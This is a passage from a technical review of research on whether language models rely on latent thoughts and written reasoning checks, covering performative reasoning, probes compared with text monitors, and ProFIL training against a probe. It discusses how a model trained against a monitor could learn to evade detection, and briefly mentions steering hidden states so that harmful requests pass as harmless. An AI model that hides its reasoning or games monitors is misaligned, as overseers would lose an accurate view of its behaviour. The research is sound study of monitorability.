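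Kshirsagar then tested the model under six conditions, with its own thoughts and with five alternatives. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| In place of the four thoughts | Before reinforcement learning, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed vector, an average of real thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
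| Random noise of the same size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (a shorter sequence) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Exact zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with the fixed vector or noise made no detectable difference, even with 1,000 positions. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by two points in the larger test, a small but statistically significant drop. The same trained model scored 61% in the main evaluation and 58% here, a difference Kshirsagar attributes to numerical variation between runs, so small differences on 100 positions mean little.

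Replacing the model's thoughts with zeros cut legal moves from 58% to 9%, but this does not by itself show that the model depended on their content. The model had never received vectors of exact zeros in training, and they mostly broke the format of its replies. In the larger test, only 19.0% of replies were in the required format with a readable move, compared with 100% normally. Of those, 59% gave a legal move, about the same share as with the real thoughts. Padding shows the same pattern, with 83.3% of replies in the right format and 55% of those legal. The replies in the right format may have come from easier positions, but there is no sign in these figures that zeros damaged the model's chess in particular.

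Noise is a better test than the fixed vector. The real thoughts hardly varied from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, so the fixed vector, which is their average, might preserve much of what they have in common. The noise has the same size as that average but a random direction. Since it did no measurable harm, the model can't have depended much on information about the board in those four positions.

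This may be because the model still wrote three parts of its explanation after the latent thoughts and could do any necessary work there. The study is also small. Its only author is an independent researcher, and it covers one training run per stage, one base model and one game.

Kshirsagar also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because with zeros it kept 9 of its 58 legal moves after training, compared with 1 of 48 before. The proportions differ significantly, but the model lost about as many legal moves after training (49) as before (47). Since zeros mainly break the format, the training may just have made the model better at keeping to it.

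### Removing and swapping Coconut's thoughts

Experiments with Coconut on other tasks have given conflicting results. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the latent thoughts from models trained on ProsQA, the logic puzzle about paths through made-up categories. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did the same on ProsQA and GSM8K's word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

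| Study | Model | Task | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | ProsQA | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two layers, trained from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Eight layers, trained from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | ProsQA | 98.0 | 97.8 |
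| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2, mixed training stages | GSM8K | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The pretrained models didn't need their thoughts on ProsQA, but GPT-2 did need them for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues also tested a control that used learned pause tokens in place of the thoughts. Removing those tokens lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4%, a much smaller drop than Coconut's, so losing the extra positions probably doesn't explain most of Coconut's drop.

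Removal may also do general damage. Hao and colleagues reported 16.5% for GPT-2 trained to answer GSM8K directly, so a score of 7.7% is worse than that of a model that never had latent thoughts. The two-layer model's 13.8% may also reflect general damage, because guessing would give about 50% if the simplified ProsQA questions offer two possible answers, as the originals do.

The last row shows that removing the latent thoughts can even help. That model's training sometimes returned to other stages, which would include examples with written steps and no latent thoughts. Without latent thoughts, the model may have gone back to writing out the steps, which would explain why it came close to the 41.9% for written reasoning.

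Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from one question into a run on another question with a different answer. They measured the effect as

recovery = 1 − D_patched / D_unpatched

where D is the distance between a run's predictions and those for the first question. If D is 4 without the patch and 1 with it, recovery is 0.75. On ProsQA, patching the thoughts recovered nothing. On GSM8K, patching all of Coconut's thoughts together gave the strongest recovery, even though the rest of the prompt came from the second question. The thoughts therefore carried information from the first question that affected the answer, although it could have been a finished result instead of intermediate steps.

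*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had reached a more negative conclusion about Coconut, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When written steps were swapped between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Swapping its latent thoughts left accuracy at about 61%. Across the four models, swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers, compared with 8% to 23% for latent thoughts.

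They also pushed the representations of written steps and latent thoughts in a direction meant to make harmful requests look harmless. With Llama 3 8B, this had the intended effect on 50% of replies when they altered written steps and 5% when they altered latent thoughts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

The swaps are weaker evidence against Coconut than they appear. Zhang and colleagues had trained these models on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, so the models had not learned to use latent thoughts for MMLU's questions and unsurprisingly ignored them there. A fairer test would swap thoughts between questions like those the model was trained on, as Aswal and colleagues did in their patching experiment.

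In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data that contained shortcuts. They made option C the correct answer to about 75% of the MMLU questions. Afterwards, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. They also trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and added passages that hinted at the answers. The model then scored nearly 100% when the passage favoured the right answer, 13% with no passage and nearly zero when the passage favoured a wrong one. Without this training, it scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

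Zhang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain Coconut's gains. Almost any model might learn to prefer C if C is usually right, though. To attribute the shortcut to latent thoughts, one would need to train another copy on the same biased data with written reasoning and show that it relied less on the shortcut. On HotpotQA, the first epoch used only written reasoning, and the rate of shortcut errors rose from 20% after that epoch to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent thoughts. But the second epoch also gave the model more training on the biased data. The researchers call their explanation of the shortcuts largely speculative.

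### Changed weights or working memory

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shapes a model's weights during training, and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as working memory when it plays. All training works by changing weights, so the gain from reinforcement learning would be in the weights whether or not the model used its thoughts this way. The disagreement is about whether the trained model uses what is in its thoughts.

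For chess and for Coconut on ProsQA, the evidence suggests that it doesn't. *CALR* (2026) reports a similar result for another latent-reasoning method. Removing or randomizing the thoughts cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with thoughts from a different example gave 0.42, and replacing them with a constant gave 0.43. The model needed something suitable in those positions, but not information about the question. Removal and noise alone would have made the model look as if it had a working memory.

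Other models do seem to use their thoughts. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) tested models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics and found that adding noise to the thoughts, replacing them or changing their order lowered accuracy. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that answers changed less often when more of the early thoughts were kept, and that inserting thoughts from other runs could steer the answer.

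*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) gives more specific evidence of a procedure. The researchers changed the connections in a graph at a chosen depth, ran the model on both versions and transplanted thoughts between the runs. In one latent design, the effect of a transplant varied with the step and the depth as it would if the model were searching outward through the graph. The pattern was less clear in a second design, and only the first seemed to rely strongly on a repeated search.

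Whether a model uses its thoughts therefore seems to depend on the task and the training, and probably on whether it can find the answer without them. GPT-2 can solve ProsQA in the pass over the question, so training on that task does little to teach it to use the thoughts. GSM8K problems and larger graphs require more computation after that pass.

A model that ignores its latent thoughts may still be reasoning internally. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call GPT-2's method on ProsQA a shortcut because the final answer already dominated the readout at the first reasoning position, before any latent steps. But a 12-layer model could in principle follow several links of the path in that first pass, as Yao, Du and colleagues' network did with its chain of people. Aswal and colleagues' patching results fit this possibility, since restoring the hidden states at the question's tokens strongly restored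 the answer on ProsQA. To find out whether GPT-2 follows the path or relies on some surface feature of the graph, researchers would have to patch the states for individual links and see whether the answer changes to the category at the end of the altered path.

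## Written checks that do not affect the answer

Kshirsagar's chess model made legal moves about as often when random noise replaced its latent thoughts. Written checks can also have no effect on the answer, in two ways. The model may not use the text of a check, so changing the text would not change the answer. Or its answer may be fixed before it writes the check, though the check reads as if the question were still open. Researchers call this second case performative reasoning.

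A model can settle on an answer before it writes a check and still use what the check contains. For example, a model that has settled on 17 + 26 = 43 may change its answer if someone alters its check to read "43 − 26 = 19". Researchers therefore alter the text to find out whether a model uses it, and cut the text off to find out when the answer settled.

### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues measure how much each sentence of written reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off just after the sentence they are testing, add "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. They do this with the original sentence and again with its numbers changed at random by up to 3. Then they repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier sentences changed as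 well. If the tested sentence contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

This gives two effects, one for each version of the earlier text (the context):

E_intact = P(y* | original context, original step) − P(y* | original context, changed step)

E_changed = P(y* | changed context, original step) − P(y* | changed context, changed step)

The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of their sizes:

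TTS = (|E_intact| + |E_changed|) / 2

E_intact shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is correct. E_changed shows whether the step can lead the model to y* when the earlier working supports a different answer. A step that repeats information from earlier lines can score near zero on E_intact and high on E_changed.

Suppose a model works out 17 + 26 = 43 and then writes the check "43 − 26 = 17". The calculation below uses invented probabilities for the answer 43.

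| Earlier working | Original check | Changed check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Changed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. Nearly all of it comes from the second row, where the check shifts the model back towards 43 after faulty working.

Real checks can score far lower. In one example, Nvidia's model Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then repeated the algebra under the heading "Check". Changing the numbers in that check moved the probability of cot x by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the original context and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the changed one. The score is the average of the two, about 3.2 × 10⁻¹².

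Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, the set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. These percentages cover all steps, and most of the low-scoring ones are intermediate calculations, so the percentages don't measure what proportion of checks are decorative.

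The low-scoring steps seem to be dispensable. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked Nemotron3-Super for the answer again, it was still almost as accurate. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 solutions shortened by removing low-scoring steps. On new MATH problems, its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

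### Why a working check can score zero

A check that confirms a right answer should not change it. If a model has 43 and checks that 43 − 26 = 17, it keeps 43, as it would have without the check. Changing the check to "43 − 26 = 19" also does little to show whether the model uses it. A model that reads the line carefully can notice the error and keep 43, and a model that skips the line also keeps 43, so both score near zero.

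Changing the context doesn't fully solve this problem, because the model can still see the original question. A model that can add 17 and 26 in a single pass may answer 43 whatever the working and the check contain. In the trigonometry example, the two tiny shifts don't show whether the probability of cot x was near 1 or near 0 after the context changed. If it stayed near 1, the model needed neither the working nor the check. If it fell to near 0, the model ignored a correct check and followed bad working, which is much better evidence that the check didn't affect the answer.

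A large share of near-zero scores on correct solutions doesn't prove that the checks are fake. If a model's first answer is right nine times in ten and its checks are perfect, nine checks in ten should leave the answer unchanged. In practice, most checks do confirm the existing answer. Kang and colleagues found this in over 90% of the reflections they examined.

Testing whether a written check affects the answer requires planting an error in the working. For example, the wrong carry from the first section makes 17 + 26 come out as 33. If the check works, the model finds that 33 − 26 is 7, not 17, and changes its answer. If the model writes "33 − 26 = 17, correct", or subtracts correctly but still answers 33, the check does not affect the answer.

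The changed context in the True Thinking Score comes close to this test, but its check is copied from the clean run. The experiment therefore measures whether a model follows a correct check inserted after faulty working, not whether it would have written one itself. The score also ignores the direction of each effect, so a check that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right answer.

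### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model's written check was correct but did not affect its answer. In each case, the earlier working contained changed numbers, every step of the check scored below 0.005, and the model gave the wrong answer. They then altered the model's hidden states to try to make it use the check.

The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9, did the same for steps scoring zero, and took the difference. They had selected only cases where the model answered incorrectly. Adding this difference to the hidden states of the check's tokens, at the most effective layer, corrected the answer in about 51% of them. In the corrected cases, the check contained what the model needed, and changing how the model processed it was enough to produce the right answer.

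The same direction could also make models follow bad steps. One test used cases where a model had answered correctly despite a step with changed numbers. Adding the direction to that step made a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters answer wrongly in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same length. With a distilled Llama model, the rates were 17.6% and 3.5%. Adding the direction also increased the model's attention to the step. The direction seems to control how much weight the model gives a step, whether the step is right or wrong.

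The 51% calls for caution because random vectors can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In a third test, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the direction to make the model disregard a bad step that had misled it. This worked in 35% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the problems, but random vectors worked in 21% to 77%. Disturbing the hidden states may be enough to weaken the influence of a misleading step. Testing random vectors on the ignored checks would show how much of the 51% depends on this particular direction.

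### Finding when the answer settled

An experimenter can track how a model's answer changes during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each step and forcing an answer. Dalton distinguishes when an answer becomes available from when it becomes stable. It is available once the model first gives it, and stable once the model keeps giving it at every later cut. If the forced answers to 17 + 26 are 33, 43, 33, 43, 43, the right answer is available at the second cut but stable only from the fourth. Dalton also limits intermediate replies to 16 tokens and doesn't count a reply as a direct answer if it resumes the calculation.

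*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three Qwen3 models and four kinds of task. The 4-billion-parameter model's forced answer changed at least once on only 32% of questions. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The answer hardly ever changed when the task was to choose a software tool, but about half of the multiple-choice questions had at least one lasting change.

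However, forced answers are somewhat unstable. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models switched to another answer and back within a few steps about three times per reply. Datta and colleagues therefore also computed a smoothed version, which counts a new answer only if it persists for several steps. An answer that never changes is also compatible with good checking if it was right from the start.

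### Easy recall and hard science questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answering with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected general-knowledge benchmark, and GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science benchmark.

Another method was a probe that predicted the model's eventual answer from its hidden states. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which combine the hidden states of all the tokens written so far and learn how much weight to give each. The last method was a text monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the reasoning up to a given point and reported which answer the text indicated. The monitor could decline to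 name an answer if the text didn't yet indicate one, which made it less likely to solve the question itself.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the hidden states contain the answer before it is evident in the text. Boppana and colleagues turned this comparison into a performativity rate. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reply and averaged the difference between the slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole reply while the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.90, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the rate is 0.45.

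| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the general-knowledge questions, both models' answers were usually readable in the hidden states near the start but became clear in the text much later. On the science questions, R1's answer emerged in the hidden states and the text at almost the same pace. Because the measure compares slopes, it would miss a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. That isn't a serious problem for R1's low figure, since all three methods started not far above chance on GPQA-Diamond.

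Boppana and colleagues attribute the contrast to difficulty, because most MMLU questions require recall and most GPQA questions require several steps. Results from smaller models support this explanation. For a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reply. The small model apparently needed some reasoning to answer questions that the largest model could answer from memory.

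R1's reasoning was performative in its reply to a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another reply, to a question about the output of a line of Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

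### Backtracking and changes of belief

The Python example suggests that a written change of mind can be genuine. To test this more widely, Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. They then selected the 215 of 522 MMLU replies in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Such turning points made up 2.0% of steps in those confident replies and 4.5% in the others. Backtracking alone was rarer, at 0.1% and 0.3% respectively. Written doubt is therefore more common when the hidden states are also uncertain, so it is not simply a habit that training has added to every reply. Boppana and colleagues write that turning points occur almost exclusively in replies with large shifts of belief, but these figures show a weaker pattern, with turning points only a little over twice as common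 in the less confident replies.

Within a reply, written turning points are also only loosely linked to changes in the probe's answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer and checked whether turning points were more common in the next ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed a good deal with the window size. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence that a reply contains real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changes.

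### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. To study questions that a model could not answer without writing, they kept only replies in which the model was wrong with no reasoning and became much more confident by the end.

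They cut each reply after every sentence and forced an answer. With p_i for the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.94, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.62. In 3,119 replies by gpt-oss-20b, the largest Δ was usually about 4.6 times the second largest.

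Gemma typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. After that point, the models often rechecked or questioned the answer, but forced answers rarely changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

They tested this by changing numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. The table gives the share of runs that kept the original answer.

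| Share of numbers changed | Changed up to the boundary, later text removed | Changed after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage, although the comparison isn't quite even. In the second condition the model could still read the original, correct working, whereas in the first the only correct text it had was the question.

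When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs but changed in 28%, so the model wasn't ignoring that text. The later text made no difference in the untouched reply, but that may be because it agreed with the answer. A confirming check would behave this way.

The way Scalena and colleagues divide the text also separates confirmations from corrections. In the replies they kept for this test, cutting at the boundary always gave the final answer, so a check that overturned an earlier answer would normally lie at or before the boundary and count as useful reasoning. The models did revise their answers before the boundary. Many of gpt-oss-20b's replies contained one or more confident wrong guesses before the final answer, and these replies were more than twice as long as those that went straight to it.

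Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text might still adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, effects that forced answering doesn't measure. They also point out that forcing an answer pushes a model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

### Agreement between text and hidden states

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked step by step whether a model had committed to the right answer internally and whether its written reasoning had reached that answer. They tested nine open models on seven sets of questions. To measure internal commitment, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states to see which token those states favour. They counted a model as committed at a given step if the right answer got a probability above 0.3, and counted the text as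 having reached the answer once it contained it.

Their main measure is the share of steps on which these two yes-or-no labels match. Suppose a ten-step reply is committed from step 4 onwards but first mentions the answer at step 8. The labels match on steps 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so agreement is 60%. Agreement averaged 61.9% across all models and questions.

This figure concerns timing, so it doesn't mean that 38.1% of steps are false or useless. If the two moments fell at random points in each reply, independently of each other, they would agree on about 67% of steps on average. By that standard, the text is a very poor guide to when the answer settled. But it is hard to judge how low the figure is, because some of the variation seems to come from the measurement. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, agreement was 0.895 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.193 for the 14-billion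 version and 0.897 for the 32-billion version. Reasoning habits are unlikely to vary so erratically with size, so the method may be picking up differences in how the models format their answers.

Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In the largest, with 58.0% of the 168,302 cases, the internal signal was already stable but the written reasoning continued. Another type, with 5.2%, looked like silent error correction, in which the text and the internal signal differed for a while and then matched again without any written correction. One would expect this pattern from internal checking, but a late change of answer for any other reason would look the same, and these cases always overlapped with other types.

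Replacing the text in the 58.0% with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Stopping at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping at a random step, which the paper takes as further evidence that the text did not affect the answer. This is weaker evidence than the replacement test, because a random stop often comes before the model has found the answer.

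Training on long reasoning had no consistent effect on agreement between the text and the internal signal. Agreement was slightly higher in distilled R1 models than in the Qwen2.5 models they came from at 14 billion parameters, slightly lower at 32 billion and about equal at 7 billion. At 32 billion, the share of mismatches in which the text continued fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, but confident contradictions rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

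### Models that did use their text

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) reports a case in which the written reasoning clearly affected the answer. Sullivan and Koller were studying whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less like human language, and they first had to confirm that their models used that reasoning. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on GSM8K's school math word problems, some models by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions.

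When Sullivan and Koller cut the reasoning off after each tenth of its length, the probability of the final answer generally kept rising until the end. The exception was a group of Gemma models trained by imitation and selected to match the lower accuracy of the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They then replaced each piece of reasoning with texts of similar length from other problems. The probability of the original answer dropped in every model, for example by 0.90 in one Qwen run and 0.34 in one Gemma run.

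The swapped texts were about as long as the originals, so the models had a similar amount of extra computation, and the content must have mattered. But the swap can't show that the models needed each step, because a text about another problem also gives them a wrong answer to copy. The truncation result is better evidence that they were still working towards the answer. The models were also very small, and the problems were hard for them. Before training, the Llama model's first answer was right only 6% of the time, so it had little chance of settling on an answer before it wrote anything.

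### Is reasoning mainly latent?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three accounts of why written reasoning helps. In the first, the gain comes mainly from the visible text. In the second, most of it comes from extra computation, whatever form that takes. Wang favours the third, in which reasoning consists mainly of a series of hidden states and the text shows only part of it.

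The case for the latent account is that hidden states often contain the answer before the text does, that researchers can improve a model's reasoning by altering its hidden states, and that ordinary written reasoning is often incomplete or misleading. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why particular hidden states matter so much. Wang calls the latent account a default working hypothesis, not a conclusion about every task. The case would be weaker if changing the text repeatedly had more effect than changing hidden states in experiments that held computation fixed, or if extra computation alone repeatedly produced the same gains.

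Boppana and colleagues' results favour a view in which the text's role depends more on the problem's difficulty. On this view, if a model can find the answer in a few passes, the later text contributes little to it. On a harder problem, hidden states still compute every step, but the model needs the text to carry intermediate results back to the first layer. Damaging the text before the commitment boundary changed answers, as this view predicts, and so did Sullivan and Koller's swaps.

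Wang allows for such cases, accepting that text can be essential in tasks that force a model to work step by step. The disagreement is mostly about how common those tasks are. Results on easy questions are weak evidence about hard ones, and a model that recalls an answer at once may not have reasoned internally either.

The position of the boundary depends on the model as well as on difficulty. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the task. But they had excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. On questions that do require writing, some models evidently write much more than others after reaching the answer.

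### Training against performative reasoning

If researchers can detect performative steps, they can also train models not to write them. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, developed a method for this called ProFIL. They began by using forced answering on a model's replies to find c, the first step after which the model could give the right answer. They labelled every later step performative. In a reply with T steps, the performative share is

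(T − c) / (T − 1)

so a ten-step reply that could have ended after step 4 scores 6/9, or 0.67. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden states of the original model, and then froze both the probe and a copy of that model.

During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes eight replies to each problem. The frozen copy processes each reply, and the probe scores it. A reply whose average score is above a threshold earns no reward, even if its answer is right. The next table compares the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first two columns of figures give the share of replies that the probe flagged as performative, except for tool use, where they give the average share of flagged steps within a reply.

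| Task | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these as reductions of 11% to 100%. The 100% reduction is from three flagged replies out of 500 to none, and the difference for tool use is within the margin of error. The clear result is on LiveCodeBench, where flagged replies fell from 35 to 10 out of 131. Peak accuracy there during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 24 problems, while the ordinary model solved 28.

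A simple length penalty shortened LiveCodeBench replies more than ProFIL did, but the share of flagged replies rose to 37.4%. The probe therefore responds to something other than length.

### Could the model just learn to satisfy the probe?

A model trained against a probe may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. ProFIL blocks one way of doing this by having the probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't lower its score by rearranging its own hidden states. It can still learn to phrase the same padding in ways that score lower.

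Parekh and Goyal checked for this using judges that had no access to the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49 of 100 LiveCodeBench replies as free of performative reasoning after ordinary training and 73 of 100 after ProFIL. (The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.) A second judge compared pairs of replies and found the ordinary model's more padded in 71% of comparisons on GSM8K and 72% on tool use. It did so in only 57% on LiveCodeBench, where the probe's scores had improved most clearly, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

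They also used forced answering to label new LiveCodeBench replies and tested whether the frozen probe could still tell performative replies from the others. Its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training, so it still ranked the performative replies higher. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay at 1.000 if the model had learned a style that lowered every score by the same amount. Together with the judges' ratings, the results suggest that the model wrote less padding, but they don't rule out that it also learned such a style.

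The labels also count everything after the first right answer as performative, even a careful check that confirms it. A model can't reliably identify its wrong answers before checking, so it has to check right ones too. Training could discourage checking altogether unless the probe can distinguish checks on right answers from checks on wrong ones. The LiveCodeBench model lost only four problems, which is too few to show whether this happened. Planting the same errors in both models' working and counting how many each model repairs would test this.

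## A test procedure for deciding whether checking has become internal

Each experiment above covers part of the question, so the procedure below combines their methods in six steps. The running example is a model that learns long sums from solutions with written checks, such as 43 − 26 = 17. The example's numbers are invented, and its measures are not standard but made up for it.

### Training and silent accuracy

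In the first step, the experimenter trains three copies of one model on the same problems with the same forward steps. The "checks" copy's training solutions also include a written check. The "no-checks" copy instead gets the same number of extra tokens that only restate the question, and the "shuffled" copy gets checks taken from other problems.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained matched pairs of this kind. One copy of each model learned from correct solutions only. The other learned from a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They did not train a copy on shuffled corrections.

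Training on shuffled text can teach a model to answer silently. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the type of word problem that Ye and colleagues used, but paired each problem with the solution to another. These models wrote irrelevant solutions and still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, including nearly all those with up to four operations. The written solutions contained nothing about the problem, so the models must have found the answers internally. An experimenter should therefore compare the checks copy with whichever control does better.

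**Step 2: testing answers alone.** The experimenter starts each reply with "Answer:" and stops it after the number. Otherwise, the model may correct an error in its written reply, and the correction may look silent because it isn't in the thinking block. In one example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, an R1 model's thinking contained the planted error 3 + 4 = 6 and ended at $20, but the model then wrote 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18 in its reply.

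In the running example, the checks copy scores 0.58 silently and both controls score 0.40. When the checks copy can write out its steps and checks, it scores 0.82. The share carried over is

(0.58 − 0.40) / (0.82 − 0.40) = 0.43

This share measures a gain in accuracy, which need not come from checking. The checks copy may just have become better at adding, as Yu and colleagues' smallest model became better at multiplication after training on verdicts. The 0.82 also includes the benefit of writing out the forward steps, so a low share wouldn't prove that checking had failed to carry over.

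In step 3, the experimenter repeats the silent test on unfamiliar inputs and formats, using longer sums, larger numbers and a different layout. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiments, a test on short, familiar problems would have made training on correct solutions and training on swapped solutions look almost equally good. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, more than any in training, models trained on correct solutions scored 58% to 83%, while those trained on swapped solutions scored 16% to 17%. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

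The controls could also outscore the checks copy on unfamiliar problems. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found that models trained on steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on out-of-distribution tasks. In the running example, however, the checks copy scores 0.45 on unfamiliar sums and the controls score 0.30, so the checks copy keeps most of its lead.

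### Planted errors

In step 4, the experimenter plants errors in the supplied working and measures how often the model recovers. A model can recover from an error by ignoring the working and solving the problem again. The checks copy gets 58% of the sums right with no working, so a recovery rate of 55% on those sums would not be evidence of checking. The experimenter therefore needs sums that the model rarely solves silently, say 4% of the time.

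The model then needs another way to reach the right answer. One solution is to put two finished workings, A and B, in the prompt, with exactly one of them correct. The model is told to give A's result unless A contains a mistake, in which case it should give B's. The recovery rate is how often the model gives B's result when A is wrong, and the needless-change rate is how often it does so when A is correct. A model that picked at random would have equal rates, and one that always gave A's result would score zero on both. The checks copy has a recovery rate of 0.55 and a needless-change rate of 0.05, while the controls have rates of 0.15 and 0.05.

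The planted mistake should carry through to the end of the working. Otherwise the model can find it by noticing that two numbers differ, as Bertolazzi and colleagues' models did.

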